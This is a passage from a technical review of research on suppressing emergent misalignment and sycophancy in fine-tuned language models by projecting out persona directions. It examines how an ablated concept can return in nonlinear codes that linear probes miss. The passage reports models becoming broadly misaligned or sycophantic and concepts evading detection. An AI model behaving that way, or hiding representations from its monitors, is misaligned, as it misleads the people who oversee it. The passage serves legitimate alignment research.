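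Their direction came from a model that was already misaligned, while Nadaf's subspace came from a model that had never been fine-tuned on bad advice. Fine-tuning may strengthen directions that extraction before fine-tuning misses. The number of layers ablated also matters. In a 32-billion-parameter model misaligned by bad medical advice, Drake and Eberstadt found that ablating the model's own persona direction in one band of layers reduced misalignment from 21.4 to 9.8 percent. Ablating it at every layer reduced misalignment to 3.1 percent, though the answers became less coherent. So the choice of directions and layers probably explains much of why Nadaf's reduction was modest.

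An ordinary misaligned model can evidently misbehave with Nadaf's subspace removed, so some routes to misalignment avoid the subspace at those three layers. Training under the projection could have developed these routes but did not, which is still a puzzle for the relocation view. Perhaps they develop only as a result of the persona growing stronger, so projecting the persona out during training prevents them. The other explanation is that the model learned very little misalignment of any kind.

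### Whether the projected model learned anything

Before the experiment, Nadaf required the projected model to retain the narrow behaviour to within 5 percentage points. The measure, narrow adherence, is the share of answers to financial questions in which the model gives reckless advice, as the training data taught it to. Adherence was 0.902 in ordinary fine-tuning, 0.000 under the projection, and 0.894 with the random subspace removed.

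The main objection to reading the zero as a success is that the projected model may not have learned the task, since it gives good financial advice after training on bad financial advice. In that case, training found no narrow solution to take the place of the persona. The projected model's average alignment score of about 93 was also close to the 95 that the original model scored under a very weak random push. On these measurements, the projected model is hard to distinguish from one that was never fine-tuned.

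Nadaf replies that narrow adherence is not independent of the main result because the same alignment score determines both, with a threshold of 50 for financial questions and 30 for the others. Anything that raises alignment on all questions will push adherence to zero in a model trained on bad advice and to one in a model trained on good advice. The perfect adherence of a benign fine-tune under the same projection is therefore no evidence that the projection is harmless.

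The reply is correct, so 0.000 should not count as a separate finding of damage, but the objection does not depend on one. The task in this dataset is to give reckless advice, and the projected model did not give any. Nadaf concedes that being a reckless financial adviser is plausibly part of the same disposition as broad misalignment, in which case no intervention could remove the disposition and keep the task.

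The checkpoints are weak evidence against the possibility that the projected model merely trained poorly. Nadaf argues that a poorly trained model would be incoherent or would become misaligned late, and this one did neither. But a model that learned almost nothing would also stay coherent and never become misaligned. Training loss would be better evidence, but Nadaf recorded only judged alignment, coherence and adherence for this model. Nadaf also built a test of whether a model can portray a competent bad author on request, but did not run it on the projected model. Failing that test would suggest that the projection had removed the ability to represent such characters in general.

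The model may also have learned to give reckless advice only while the projection is on. The untouched model's activations lie on the careful side of the persona subspace, so setting that component to zero moves the model part of the way toward recklessness. Fine-tuning could then have moved it the rest of the way through other directions. Removing the projection after fine-tuning would restore the careful component and therefore the good advice. Generating answers from the same model with the projection on would test this, but Nadaf does not list that condition.

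### Projecting a direction out and pushing away from it

Insecure code is a better test than financial advice because the narrow task is easier to tell apart from the broad misbehaviour. Drake and Eberstadt ran this test on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with a rank-32 adapter. They projected out a single persona direction in a band of late layers throughout training and evaluated the model without the projection. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 4.75 percent to 1.6 percent, compared with 4.4 percent when they projected out a random direction.

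The habit of writing insecure code seems to have survived. The model's coherent code was insecure 8.0 percent of the time, compared with 10.4 percent when they removed a random direction. This is the best evidence from these experiments that a projection can reduce the broad behaviour without preventing the narrow one. But both numbers are far below the 27.8 percent they report for an ordinary adapter, which makes the evidence less convincing. Perhaps any projection weakens the habit, or perhaps the figures are not directly comparable.

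The effect on misalignment is also small in absolute terms. In a single training run, with 800 answers per condition, the number of misaligned answers fell from 38 to 13. Ordinary runs vary a lot. One fine-tune with a different seed produced a single misaligned response among 251 coherent prose answers. The random-direction control makes it less likely that the drop came from a lucky run, but ruling that out would take several seeds.

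Drake and Eberstadt found the opposite effect when they pushed the activations away from the persona during training. They fully fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice. In their first run, misalignment rose from 24.0 to 51.2 percent once they switched the push off. Over three seeds, the average rose from 24.2 to 49.7 percent, while pushing along random directions gave 15.5 to 19.4 percent.

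They explain this as compensation. Suppose the training loss is lowest when the activation along the persona direction is 3. If the push subtracts 2 on every forward pass, the weights must produce 5 to reach 3. When the push stops, the activation stays at 5 and the model is more misaligned than after ordinary training. A projection sets the value to zero whatever the weights produce, so producing more along the same direction does not lower the loss.

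| Source | Intervention | Model and training | Misaligned without it | With it | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf | Projection during training | 14B, LoRA, risky financial advice | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Nadaf | Projection after training | 14B, LoRA, harmful advice | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Projection during training | 32B, LoRA, insecure code | 4.75% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
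| Drake and Eberstadt | Projection after training | 32B, full fine-tuning, bad medical advice | 21.4% | 9.8% | about 22% |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Pushing away during training | 7B, full fine-tuning, bad medical advice | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% |

Drake and Eberstadt's two projection results both come from models with 32 billion parameters, and only the one on insecure code applied the projection during training. Nadaf describes them as the same operation at two other model sizes. This error weakens Nadaf's argument that the kind of operation alone explains why misalignment fell in some experiments and rose in another. Neither paper includes an experiment that projects the persona out during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice.

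That missing experiment would be a hard test of the view that blocked concepts do not come back. The compensation suggests that training on the medical data still strongly favours the persona, since otherwise the weights would not have changed to overcome the push. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing the direction works when the persona is a shortcut for a task like insecure code, but can backfire with openly harmful advice. Nadaf's projection did prevent misalignment from openly harmful advice, though on a different model and with LoRA, so Drake and Eberstadt's warning may apply to pushing and not to projection.

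### The original results as later papers report them

According to Drake and Eberstadt, the roughly tenfold reduction in the CAFT paper's coding model came from directions the researchers found with principal component analysis. The reduction in Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, was about sixfold. Drake and Eberstadt think the shortcut account predicts the success on insecure code.

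Nadaf is more guarded about the size of the effect. In Nadaf's reading, no single experiment produced the round tenfold figure, and results for each model varied by "a factor of several" depending on whether the directions came from principal components or a sparse autoencoder. This variation is relevant to whether the concept moves to other directions. If ablation worked by removing the one representation that training needed, two reasonable attempts to find that representation should have had similar effects, unless one of them missed part of it.

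Nadaf also reports that interpreting the components was essential. When Casademunt and colleagues ablated the leading components without first checking what they represented, misalignment disappeared but the model no longer learned the intended task. Preventing misalignment is therefore easy if the model does not also have to learn the task, which is why the missing evidence about whether it did matters so much in Nadaf's own experiment. Adding 100 benign examples to the training data had the same end result as CAFT, so the method is mainly useful to developers who cannot change the data.

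### What good behaviour leaves open

All of these results are rates of misaligned answers, which depend on how researchers collect and score the answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, argue that the usual rates depend heavily on the small set of questions, the judge and the thresholds, and can fail to distinguish misalignment from a loss of capability. They compared eight kinds of misbehaviour across 8 models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. A rate of zero avoids some of these problems, but only for the kinds of question in the test. Nadaf cites work in which misalignment reappeared under particular prompts after common safety measures, and the projected model was not tested with such prompts.

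Even a perfect measure of behaviour would not show what the model represents, because a model can represent a persona that it cannot reliably express in its behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt could detect the persona in the activations of Qwen2.5-32B before instruction tuning, with an AUROC of about 0.89. When they strengthened the persona direction in that model, it mostly became incoherent rather than misaligned.

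A change in internal measurements does not always come with a change in behaviour. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly misaligned and realigned models, and found that sudden changes in the direction of the LoRA weights did not consistently track misaligned answers. They measured an adapter's path through training, which provides little evidence about the persona directions themselves, but their result is still a reason not to infer one kind of change from the other.

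Nadaf's projected model could resemble the base model, with the persona readable but unused. It could also contain a new encoding that its later layers never learned to use, or that they use only in situations the test didn't cover. Nadaf did not probe the model after training, either along the ablated directions or outside them.

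## Whether the training data still reward the ablated concept

If projecting a concept out leaves the training error unchanged, gradient descent creates no pressure to bring the concept back. In the linear model described earlier, training rebuilds an unwanted feature only while E(δx_u), the correlation between the model's remaining error and the feature, is nonzero. Rebuilding can therefore stop when the feature is only partly back.

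The correlation can also reach zero while the concept is still absent, because other features may correct the same errors. How much of the concept returns depends on which other features in the training data could correct those errors, and on how quickly the model learns to use them.

### A cue and a wanted feature that always agree

An invented example illustrates the linear result. Suppose a cue and a wanted feature are both +1 or both −1 in every training example, and the target equals their shared value. Before the ablation, the wanted feature contributes 0.6 of the prediction and the cue contributes 0.4. The part of the head that remains after the projection has length 1 and stays fixed.

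Projecting out the cue leaves a gap of 0.4. Since the two features never differ, they have the same correlation with the error and grow at the same rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step adds 0.04 to each, which shrinks the gap to 0.32. The second step adds 0.032 to each. This continues until each has closed half the gap, with the wanted feature at 0.8 and the cue at 0.2.

The model now relies on the cue half as much as before. It fits the data perfectly, so more training changes nothing. If the wanted feature had already contributed 1 when the projection began, there would have been no error to correct, and the cue's contribution would have stayed at zero. If the wanted feature had contributed nothing, the feature and the cue would each have ended at 0.5.

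The equal split depends on keeping the head fixed. If the head trains too, the wanted feature ends up at about 0.83 and the other at about 0.17. This happens because a stronger head amplifies whatever the model already writes along the direction the head reads, and at first the model writes only the wanted feature there.

Most real cues sometimes disagree with the wanted feature, and the outcome depends on which feature the labels follow in those cases. If they follow the wanted feature, a slower second phase of training returns the cue's weight to zero. If the cue carries real information of its own, as in Fel and colleagues' linear model, the slow phase restores that weight in full. When the cue and the wanted feature have a correlation of 0.95, the slow phase is 39 times slower than the fast one, so a short fine-tuning run might complete little of it.

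Long before CAFT, *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this kind of competition. Once a network has learned one predictive feature, little error is left from which to learn the others. In one experiment, the researchers made every dog photo brighter and every cat photo darker, and the network then classified the images by brightness alone. Ablating a cue during training is meant to make the network reduce its error with the wanted feature first, instead of with the cue.

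The linear example uses squared error, whereas classifiers and language models usually train with cross-entropy. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) notes that results for one do not readily carry over to the other. With cross-entropy, the error on a correctly classified example shrinks but never reaches zero, so training could keep weakly pushing the model toward a perfectly matching cue for as long as it runs.

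### Birds and backgrounds

The Waterbirds experiments closely resemble the worked example. Fel and colleagues used a perfectly confounded training set of 2,066 images and tested on 256 other birds, each shown on both land and water. The model was DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder, with a small network on top to predict the class, and all of its weights could change during training. Their main measure was worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. It was 51.6 percent without intervention.

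These runs, in which the encoder changes, are mainly evidence about attribution penalties rather than projections. An attribution penalty penalises the class score's dependence on the background direction. One version, Gradient × Input, multiplies the score's sensitivity along that direction by the activation's component along it and squares the result. The model can lower the penalty if it stops using the background, stops encoding it, or encodes it in another direction.

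The researchers estimated the background direction from 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds so that the birds cancelled out. When they recomputed it every 100 steps, the penalties raised worst-group accuracy to between 93 and 97.7 percent. A projection gave similar accuracy when they froze the encoder, which prevented the background from moving to other directions. The bird alone is therefore enough to get nearly every label right, so in terms of the worked example, the wanted feature can supply almost the full 1.

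However, it does not do so immediately. In the worked example, training closes part of the gap by using the bird and part by encoding the background in a new way. The example therefore predicts both changes described earlier under a fixed penalised direction, the rise in accuracy and the drift of the background's encoding.

Drift shows that the encoding moved, but not that the model uses it, so the researchers also tracked how much the class score depended on the background's current direction. They compared runs that recomputed the penalised direction every 50, 500 or 5,000 steps, with ten random seeds for each interval. The dependence dropped sharply after each update, but with the longer intervals it could then grow back, so the model was using the new encoding. With updates every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85 percent to about 95 percent after the first update and stayed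 there.

Each update removes the cue again and leaves a new gap. In the worked example, removing the cue's 0.2 would leave the wanted feature at 0.8. Training would then split the gap equally, bringing the wanted feature to 0.9 and the cue to 0.1. The next round would bring them to 0.95 and 0.05. This assumes that each removal affects only the cue, which is doubtful given the earlier argument about mixing. Accuracy did fall further after updates at the longer intervals, then recovered.

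Waterbirds also provides direct evidence of mixing, so it supports the mixing prediction more than the sycophancy experiment does. In ResNet-50, an older image network, the new part of the background direction became increasingly aligned with the bird direction. In DINOv2, the mixing was temporary. The cosine similarity between the current background direction and the bird direction reached 0.36 early in training, then returned to nearly zero.

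Waterbirds is a favourable case because birds are easy to recognise. Fel and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Of the 1,152 training images, half showed a collapsed lung with a chest drain, the tube that treats it, and half showed neither. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3 percent, and even training on balanced data gave only 56.0 percent. The encoder was frozen, so the drain concept could not move to another direction. The linear result suggests, but does not show, that with a trainable encoder more of the drain concept would have returned than of the Waterbirds background, because a collapsed lung is much harder to learn to recognise than a bird. The encoder could also have compensated for the ablation by memorising individual training images.

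### A concept that no single example shows

It can be hard to tell from the training data whether they reward a concept. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Blank, Ying and colleagues found that OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, becomes more sycophantic during preference training. They measured sycophancy by how often the model changes its answer to a factual question when the user objects. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), teaches the model to favour one reply from each pair in the training data.

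Fel and colleagues had a judge model read the preference pairs, and it flagged less than 1 percent as sycophantic. More of the flagged replies were rejected ones than preferred ones. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 examples that a probe had linked to sycophancy, but this had little effect on the behaviour, although the same technique works for other behaviours. Six other training objectives that contrast good and bad replies produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO.

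The likely source is the difference between the two models that wrote the replies. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the preferred replies, is more than ten times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. OLMo may learn to resemble Qwen3-32B more than Qwen3-0.6B in every respect, including sycophancy. This is compatible with the linear result because E(δx_u) is an average over the whole dataset. A correlation too small to notice in any one pair could still produce a steady push over 125,000 pairs.

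In the sycophancy experiment described earlier, Fel and colleagues trained OLMo on these pairs with a Gradient × Input penalty at layer 17 of 32. The model kept the benchmark gains from DPO while its sycophancy stayed near the starting level. In one run of 975 steps, they tracked the representation and recomputed the penalised direction every ten steps. By step 50, the sycophancy direction had turned by less than half a degree. The growth outside the original direction later levelled off.

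One would expect this if the pressure to rebuild fades as the model learns the preferences in other ways. But the learning rate also fell steadily after the first tenth of the run, which would slow any change in the representation. The frequent updates to the penalty also left a new encoding little time to grow before the penalty reached it. A single run is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

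The penalty also prevented the increase in sycophancy when the direction stayed fixed throughout training. This suggests that the pressure to relearn the concept faded, or at least that the model rebuilds the concept slowly. A run with a fixed direction and a constant learning rate, measured in the same way, would be a much better test.

The refitted probe's perfect score in this experiment also needs caution, because the test replies came from a small set of templates. In the sycophantic replies the model apologises and changes its answer, and in the others it stands by its answer. The probe read only the words before the answer, so it had the easy task of distinguishing an apology from a refusal to back down. The perfect score shows that the probe could still detect this distinction, but it is weaker evidence about subtler forms of sycophancy.

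### How much bad advice and insecure code reward a persona

Every training example in the emergent misalignment datasets is bad, so the unwanted concept does not vary as a background does. A malicious persona could still lower the loss by making bad completions more likely everywhere. In the formula, x_u is then 1 for every example, and E(δx_u) is the average error.

The closest measurement in a language model is Drake and Eberstadt's test of the persona's effect on the training loss, described earlier. They compared four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. The order of the datasets was the same whether they were ranked by the persona's remaining effect on the loss after full fine-tuning or by their rates of broad misalignment. This supports the idea that the persona persists where it still helps fit the data. With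 only four datasets, though, a perfect match would happen by chance one time in 24.

How much bad data it takes to make a model broadly misaligned also depends on the subject. Drake and Eberstadt cite Wang and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o became broadly misaligned when about 25 percent of its health advice was wrong, but for code the figure was about 75 percent. They also cite a 2026 paper by Soligo and colleagues that describes broad misalignment as having lower loss than the narrow solution. If that is generally true, training would still favour the persona somewhat after a model had found a narrow way to do the task.

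For 75 groups of unrelated questions, Nadaf calculated whether the first training step would make a misaligned answer more likely relative to an aligned one. A step on insecure code increased this relative likelihood more than a step on the same code presented as teaching material. The size of the effect for each group of questions predicted much of what happened over the next 375 steps.

The relationship also holds roughly in reverse. If training on the code makes misaligned answers more likely, a small weight change that makes such answers more likely should also lower the loss on the code. So insecure code seems to reward misalignment from the start, but the reward is small and not very specific. The difference between the two versions of the code was only about 7 percent of the effect they shared, and a step on ordinary, harmless chat had an even larger effect in the same direction. When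 the finished models answered freely, those trained on insecure code were no more misaligned than those trained on the teaching version.

If the reward matters, removing it should work at least as well as blocking the concept's direction. Inoculation prompting removes it by asking for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts and dropping the request after training. Because the request already accounts for the insecure code, a more malicious persona no longer helps to predict it. Drake and Eberstadt found that this reduced misaligned answers from 4.75 percent to zero, whereas their projection left 1.6 percent. The experiments were small, but the comparison fits the view that a projection leaves some of the reward in place.

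Inoculation worked much less well against sycophancy in Fel and colleagues' experiments, reducing it only when the model also failed to learn some of what DPO should have taught it. They suspect that methods like this need the behaviour to be visible in the data, so that the prompt can explain it.

The linear result also makes the missing training loss figures from Nadaf's main experiment more important. If the projected model's training loss stayed high, the persona would presumably still have helped reduce it, and its failure to return would be strong evidence against relocation. If the loss fell as far as usual, the model must have found another way to fit the bad advice, at least while the projection was on. The same misalignment rate would then be weak evidence of how training responds to an error that only the persona can correct.

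### Learning rate, training length and layers

In the linear model, lowering the learning rate slows the learning of every feature equally. Training takes more steps to close the gap, but the wanted feature and the cue each end up with the same share as they would at a higher rate. A lower learning rate would help only if something else depends on the number of steps, such as a fixed stopping point or the interval between updates to the ablated direction.

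Fel and colleagues found that in DPO without a penalty, a lower learning rate led to less sycophancy but also less learning from the preference data. They compared update intervals on Waterbirds at only one encoder learning rate, so their claim that the rate affects how quickly the background returns rests on the theory.

The evidence on training length is mixed. A second epoch brought misalignment back under Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty but hardly at all in Nadaf's projected run. Both experiments used bad financial advice as training data, but they differed in the model, the constraint, the choice of directions and the number of constrained layers. Drake and Eberstadt trained for only one epoch, so their projection result does not show whether misalignment would have returned later.

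Longer training should affect the risk of relocation mainly when the projected model still makes errors that the concept could correct. In the worked example, training for ten times as long after the gap has closed would not strengthen the cue. The number of epochs is therefore a poor guide to the risk unless one also knows the training loss.

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds also depended on which layer was penalized. It was 93 to 97.7 percent with penalties at the last layer and 85.9 to 93.8 percent with penalties at an earlier layer. This may be because an earlier penalty leaves more layers after it that can recover and use the background, but the researchers did not isolate this cause.

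In OLMo, they also copied weights from the penalised model into an ordinary DPO model to test which layers reduced sycophancy. Copying five consecutive layers that ended at or just after the penalised layer reproduced up to 76 percent of the reduction. Copying a single layer below the penalised layer reproduced at most 20 percent, and copying one above it reproduced none. These results show where training reduced the behaviour, but training may rebuild the concept in different layers when a projection removes it.

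For CAFT, ablating more layers likely has two opposing effects. It leaves fewer places where later layers can write the concept back along the original direction. But it may also remove more information that the task needs, which would leave a larger error and strengthen the training pressure to rebuild the concept in other directions. It is unclear which effect is larger, because none of these experiments varied only the number of layers ablated during training.

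## What repeated ablation does

If a concept returns along a new direction, developers could try to find that direction and ablate it too. They could do this at regular intervals during fine-tuning, or whenever a newly fitted probe detects the concept again. The result depends on how often they do it and on what the layers above the ablation can decode.

### Repeating the search on frozen activations

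Researchers repeated ablations several years before CAFT, but on fixed sets of vectors. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in *Null It Out* (2020) to remove a protected attribute, such as gender, from text representations. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and trains a new classifier on what remains. It repeats these steps until new classifiers can no longer recover the attribute. One projection is often not enough, because several directions can each carry part of the information.

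For example, let T be +1 when the attribute is present and −1 when it is absent, and let each activation be (T + n, n), where n is normally distributed noise with variance 1. Subtracting the second number from the first gives exactly T, so the best classifier uses the direction (1, −1). Projecting out that direction leaves (T/2 + n, T/2 + n). A new classifier that checks whether T/2 + n is positive is right about 69 percent of the time, so INLP needs a second round, which removes everything that is left, including the noise.

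The difference of means needs only one round here. The two averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so projecting out the first coordinate leaves (0, n), which contains no information about T. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports a similar result for gender in word vectors. One projection along the difference of means blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did and disturbed the rest of the space less. INLP did better on one test of biased word associations, but according to the paper, the extra rounds are unlikely to have removed subtler bias, partly because most of their effects appeared after linear classifiers had already been blocked. *Shielded Representations* (2023) adds that each round of INLP shortens the vectors, so enough rounds would reduce them to zero.

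With frozen activations, the search must eventually end, because each round removes at least one dimension and nothing puts the information back. Repeating the search before fine-tuning could therefore help CAFT when the concept already occupies several directions, but it cannot find directions that training has not yet created. During fine-tuning, the layers below the ablation keep changing, and they can write the concept into any dimension that is still available.

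INLP keeps every projection in place, but developers who repeat an ablation during training can either accumulate ablated directions or replace the old direction with the new one. Replacement keeps the ablated subspace small, but it also makes the old direction available to the model again.

### Refitting the ablation in a toy network

Fel and colleagues tested replacing the ablated direction in the small residual network described earlier, which has one nonlinear block below the ablation and one above it. Every K steps, they recomputed the direction along which the stream varies with the unwanted feature and ablated it instead of the previous one. Ablating this single direction is always enough to stop linear probes from detecting the feature at that moment. They computed the direction from the whole stream, so it accounts for the old encoding and anything training has added.

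They used a linear probe and a nonlinear probe to predict the unwanted feature from the projected stream, and scored each by R², the share of the feature's variance that the probe predicts. They also computed a new ablation from scratch and measured the network's accuracy right after applying it. A drop in accuracy means the network was relying on a linear encoding that the new ablation removed. If accuracy stays above what the wanted features alone allow, the network must be getting the unwanted feature in some other way.

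The table gives results from late in training, including those for the fixed-ablation run from earlier. The last column shows the best possible accuracy without and with the unwanted feature.

| Steps between refits | Seeds | Linear probe, R² | Nonlinear probe, R² | Accuracy after a new ablation | Best accuracy without / with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never refitted | 5 | 1.00 by step 100 | At least as good | 57–60% | 60.8% / 79.2% |
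| 20 | 5 | 0.12–0.27 | 0.95–0.96 | 79% | 60.8% / 79.2% |
| 20 or more | 1 | 0.90–0.93 | At least as good | about 50% | 65.2% / 80.6% |
| 10 or fewer | 1 | at most 0.014 | 0.99 | 80% | 65.2% / 80.6% |

In the single-seed run, the outcome depended on the interval between ablations, with the change falling somewhere between 10 and 20 steps. At longer intervals, the network rebuilt a linear encoding after each ablation. At shorter intervals, linear probes recovered almost nothing, but the network was still nearly as accurate as it could be with full use of the unwanted feature. Someone who checked only a refitted linear probe in that case would have wrongly concluded that the ablation had worked.

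The two sets of runs gave different results for an interval of 20 steps. In the run with one seed, the encoding stayed linear throughout. In all five seeds of the other experiment, it was linear for roughly the first 500 steps and nonlinear after that. By step 800 at the latest, accuracy after a new ablation was within one percentage point of the best achievable. The best achievable accuracy also differs between the experiments, so the number of seeds was not the only change. The boundary of 10 to 20 steps is therefore specific to one small network on one task, and it would be unwise to assume it holds for a language model. Even in the toy network, the outcome after a few hundred steps can differ from the outcome after a thousand.

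### Why the interval matters

The linear encoding grows at full speed immediately after an ablation because the layers above already read the direction in which it forms. A nonlinear code grows slowly at first because one part of the network must learn to write it and another must learn to decode it. Strengthening the code barely reduces the error while the layers above can't decode it, and learning to decode it barely helps while the code is weak.

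If refits are rare, the linear encoding closes most of the gap in accuracy soon after each one, leaving little error for the nonlinear code to correct. With a fixed ablation, the nonlinear code shrank from 8–10 percent of the stream's typical size to 5–6 percent. Frequent refits remove the linear encoding before it can close much of the gap, but they don't remove the nonlinear code. Fel and colleagues found that the nonlinear code kept growing from one refit to the next, while the linear encoding had to form again each time.

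This also suggests why the linear probe eventually detected almost nothing even just before a refit, when the linear encoding had had the longest time to recover. Once the code supplies the unwanted feature, the network's errors no longer vary much with that feature, so the training pressure to rebuild it linearly should fade, as it would if a wanted feature had corrected the same errors.

Refitting less often avoids the nonlinear code, but the rebuilt encoding overlaps with directions that the task needs, so ablating it also removes some of what the task uses. In the two-dimensional example from earlier, one training step under the ablation moved the unwanted feature's column from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.64, 0.77). Ablating this new direction instead of the original one cuts the wanted feature's contribution to the prediction from 1 to about 0.97, if the rest of the model stays fixed. After a full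 rebuild, the column would be (1, 0.5), and ablating that direction instead would cut the contribution to 0.6.

With the longer intervals, the toy network's accuracy fell to about 50 percent just after a new ablation, well below the 65.2 percent it could have reached using the wanted features.

Standard CAFT never refits its directions, so it corresponds to the first row of the table. Based on the toy experiment, a concept that returns under standard CAFT would mostly return in linear form, where a new linear probe could find it. The nonlinear code is mainly a danger for developers who respond to the concept's return by ablating repeatedly.

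### The product code

The code that Fel and colleagues found is approximately the unwanted feature multiplied by a combination of the wanted ones. A simplified version shows how this prevents a linear probe from detecting the unwanted feature. Let the unwanted feature x_u and one wanted feature x_c each be +1 or −1, independently and equally often. The layer contains x_c and the product p = x_u × x_c, but not x_u by itself.

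| x_u | x_c | p | x_c + p | Size of x_c + p, minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

As in the earlier example of a nonlinear code, the two coordinates x_c and p agree when the concept is present and disagree when it is absent, so no weighted sum of them can detect it. The difference of means would be zero, so there would be no direction to ablate.

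The last column still equals x_u in every row. A network can compute it from the absolute value of x_c + p alone, which takes two ReLU units. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(y) + ReLU(−y) equals |y|.

Writing the product is just as easy. A unit that adds the two features computes ReLU(x_c + x_u), which is 2 when both are +1 and 0 otherwise. For these values, that is exactly

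½ (1 + x_c + x_u + x_c x_u)

The linear ablation removes the direction in which the stream moves, on average, when x_u changes. The product contributes nothing to that average movement, so at least part of the product remains in the other dimensions. The features in the toy network are continuous rather than ±1, but a fit of the same general form explained 92 to 94 percent of the code's variance.

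Part of the code exists before any ablation because ordinary units produce the product automatically. Fel and colleagues ablated the unwanted feature's direction in untrained networks. A linear probe could no longer read the feature, but a nonlinear probe still read it with an R² of 0.94 to 0.95. If a nonlinear probe finds the concept after CAFT, that alone does not show that fine-tuning moved it there, since the same probe could well have found it before fine-tuning.

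In the runs with refitting, the code grew during training from 8 or 9 percent of the stream's typical size to 27 to 29 percent, and the block above learned to decode it. Accuracy after a new ablation is the best evidence that the block learned this, since it was close to the level without the feature in the first few hundred steps and rose to 79 percent only later. The probes alone could not have shown that the network was using the code.

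### A code needs a decoder

A linear layer can only form weighted sums, so it can't use a product code. Fel and colleagues confirmed this by removing the block above the ablation, so that the linear head was applied directly to the projected stream. With refits every 10 steps, a nonlinear probe could still recover the unwanted feature with an R² of 0.93, but accuracy was at the chance level of 50 percent.

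In a version with five seeds and refits every 20 steps, accuracy was also at chance after about 600 steps, and the network gave nearly the same output for every input. Each time the network rebuilt the unwanted feature, it placed it in the direction through which the head read the wanted features, so each refit removed some of those too. The network had no way to decode a product, so it never escaped this cycle.

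CAFT applies its projections in the middle of a language model, and at least some of them have many nonlinear layers above them. Those layers could in principle decode a product, so the architecture doesn't prevent the model from using one as a code. Once learned, such a code would keep working after the developers remove the projections, because the model doesn't need them to write or decode the product.

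One possible response is to ablate with a nonlinear probe instead. *Shielded Representations* describes a way to do this on vectors that a model has already produced. Suppose a small neural network reads an activation h and outputs f(h), the log-odds that the concept is present. The method replaces h with

h − f(h) ∇f / ‖∇f‖²

where ∇f is the gradient of f at h. This moves each activation to approximately the point where the probe is undecided. If f is a linear probe without a constant term, the formula reduces to the ordinary projection. If f is nonlinear, the direction of the correction differs from one activation to the next, so it can act on a code that has no fixed direction.

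If a model is still training, nonlinear ablation would probably lead it to keep finding new ways to encode the concept. The product of two features is the simplest code that a linear ablation misses, and Fel and colleagues note that their analysis doesn't rule out a model using products of several features, or spreading a concept over layers or token positions. They knew of no earlier work that trained a network under repeated linear ablation, so there is even less evidence about nonlinear ablation.

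### The same signature in an image encoder

Waterbirds, the image task with matching birds and backgrounds, is a more realistic case than the toy network, which was built to make relocation easy to study. Fel and colleagues tried LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023) on this task. LEACE makes the smallest linear edit to the activations that makes their average the same with and without a concept. After the edit, no linear classifier can predict the concept from the activations better than one that always gives the same answer.

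In one experiment, LEACE was applied at block 9 of DINOv2, an intermediate layer, while the entire encoder continued to train. At that layer, the original background direction had an AUROC of 0.44 and a refitted linear probe had 0.59, both close to guessing, but nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98. Land and water backgrounds had the same average activation, but their activations spread out in different directions around it, so the background could still be identified from how the coordinates varied together.

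Linear probes could recover the background again within two layers of the edit. Those layers evidently turned the nonlinear code back into a linear one, much as the block above the ablation does in the toy network. Nonlinear probes could also recover the background at block 9 after INLP or ordinary projection, while probe accuracy along the original direction fell to chance. This matters for CAFT because it uses ordinary projection at intermediate layers.

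It is less clear that training put the background into this form. One of the nonlinear probes that scored above 0.98 was trained on the original model, and it probably would not have scored so well if the later training had created the code. More likely, much of the nonlinear information was there from the start and LEACE did not remove it. The researchers claim only that the background survives in how the activations vary, not that DINOv2 uses the exact code from the toy network.

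There is also no direct measurement of how much the classifier used the background at this point. Attribution penalties gave higher worst-group accuracy than the ablation methods at block 9, which is consistent with background information still reaching the classifier. But the methods differ in other ways that could also explain the gap.

### What happened at the final layer

After LEACE or a projection at DINOv2's last layer, by contrast, neither the original direction nor the refitted nonlinear probe detected the background. Fel and colleagues interpret this as erasure, since any information that reached the classifier should also have been available to a probe with at least the classifier's capacity.

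However, those probes took the edited activations as input. In further runs, the researchers refitted LEACE at every training step and probed the activations just before the edit. Both the linear and nonlinear probes had an AUROC above 0.96, and the difference between the average activations for land and water kept about 90 percent of its original length. The encoder had kept representing the background, and LEACE had removed it on every forward pass.

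CAFT removes its projection before deployment, so a probe placed after the hook shows what later layers received during training, not what they receive at deployment. A concept that seemed to be gone from the final layer could be available again as soon as the projection is removed, although the classifier would not necessarily have learned to use it.

Fel and colleagues also conclude that no nonlinear code formed at the final layer, because the nonlinear probe never beat the linear one by more than 0.004. This is weak evidence before the edit, when the linear probe was already so accurate that a nonlinear one had little room to improve on it. The nonlinear probe's failure after the edit is more informative. They attribute the absence of a nonlinear code to the classifier at this layer, which they say is linear and could not use a product code. That would fit the toy network with a linear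 head, but they describe the classifier in their main runs with a trainable encoder as a small nonlinear network, so the explanation may not cover all the experiments.

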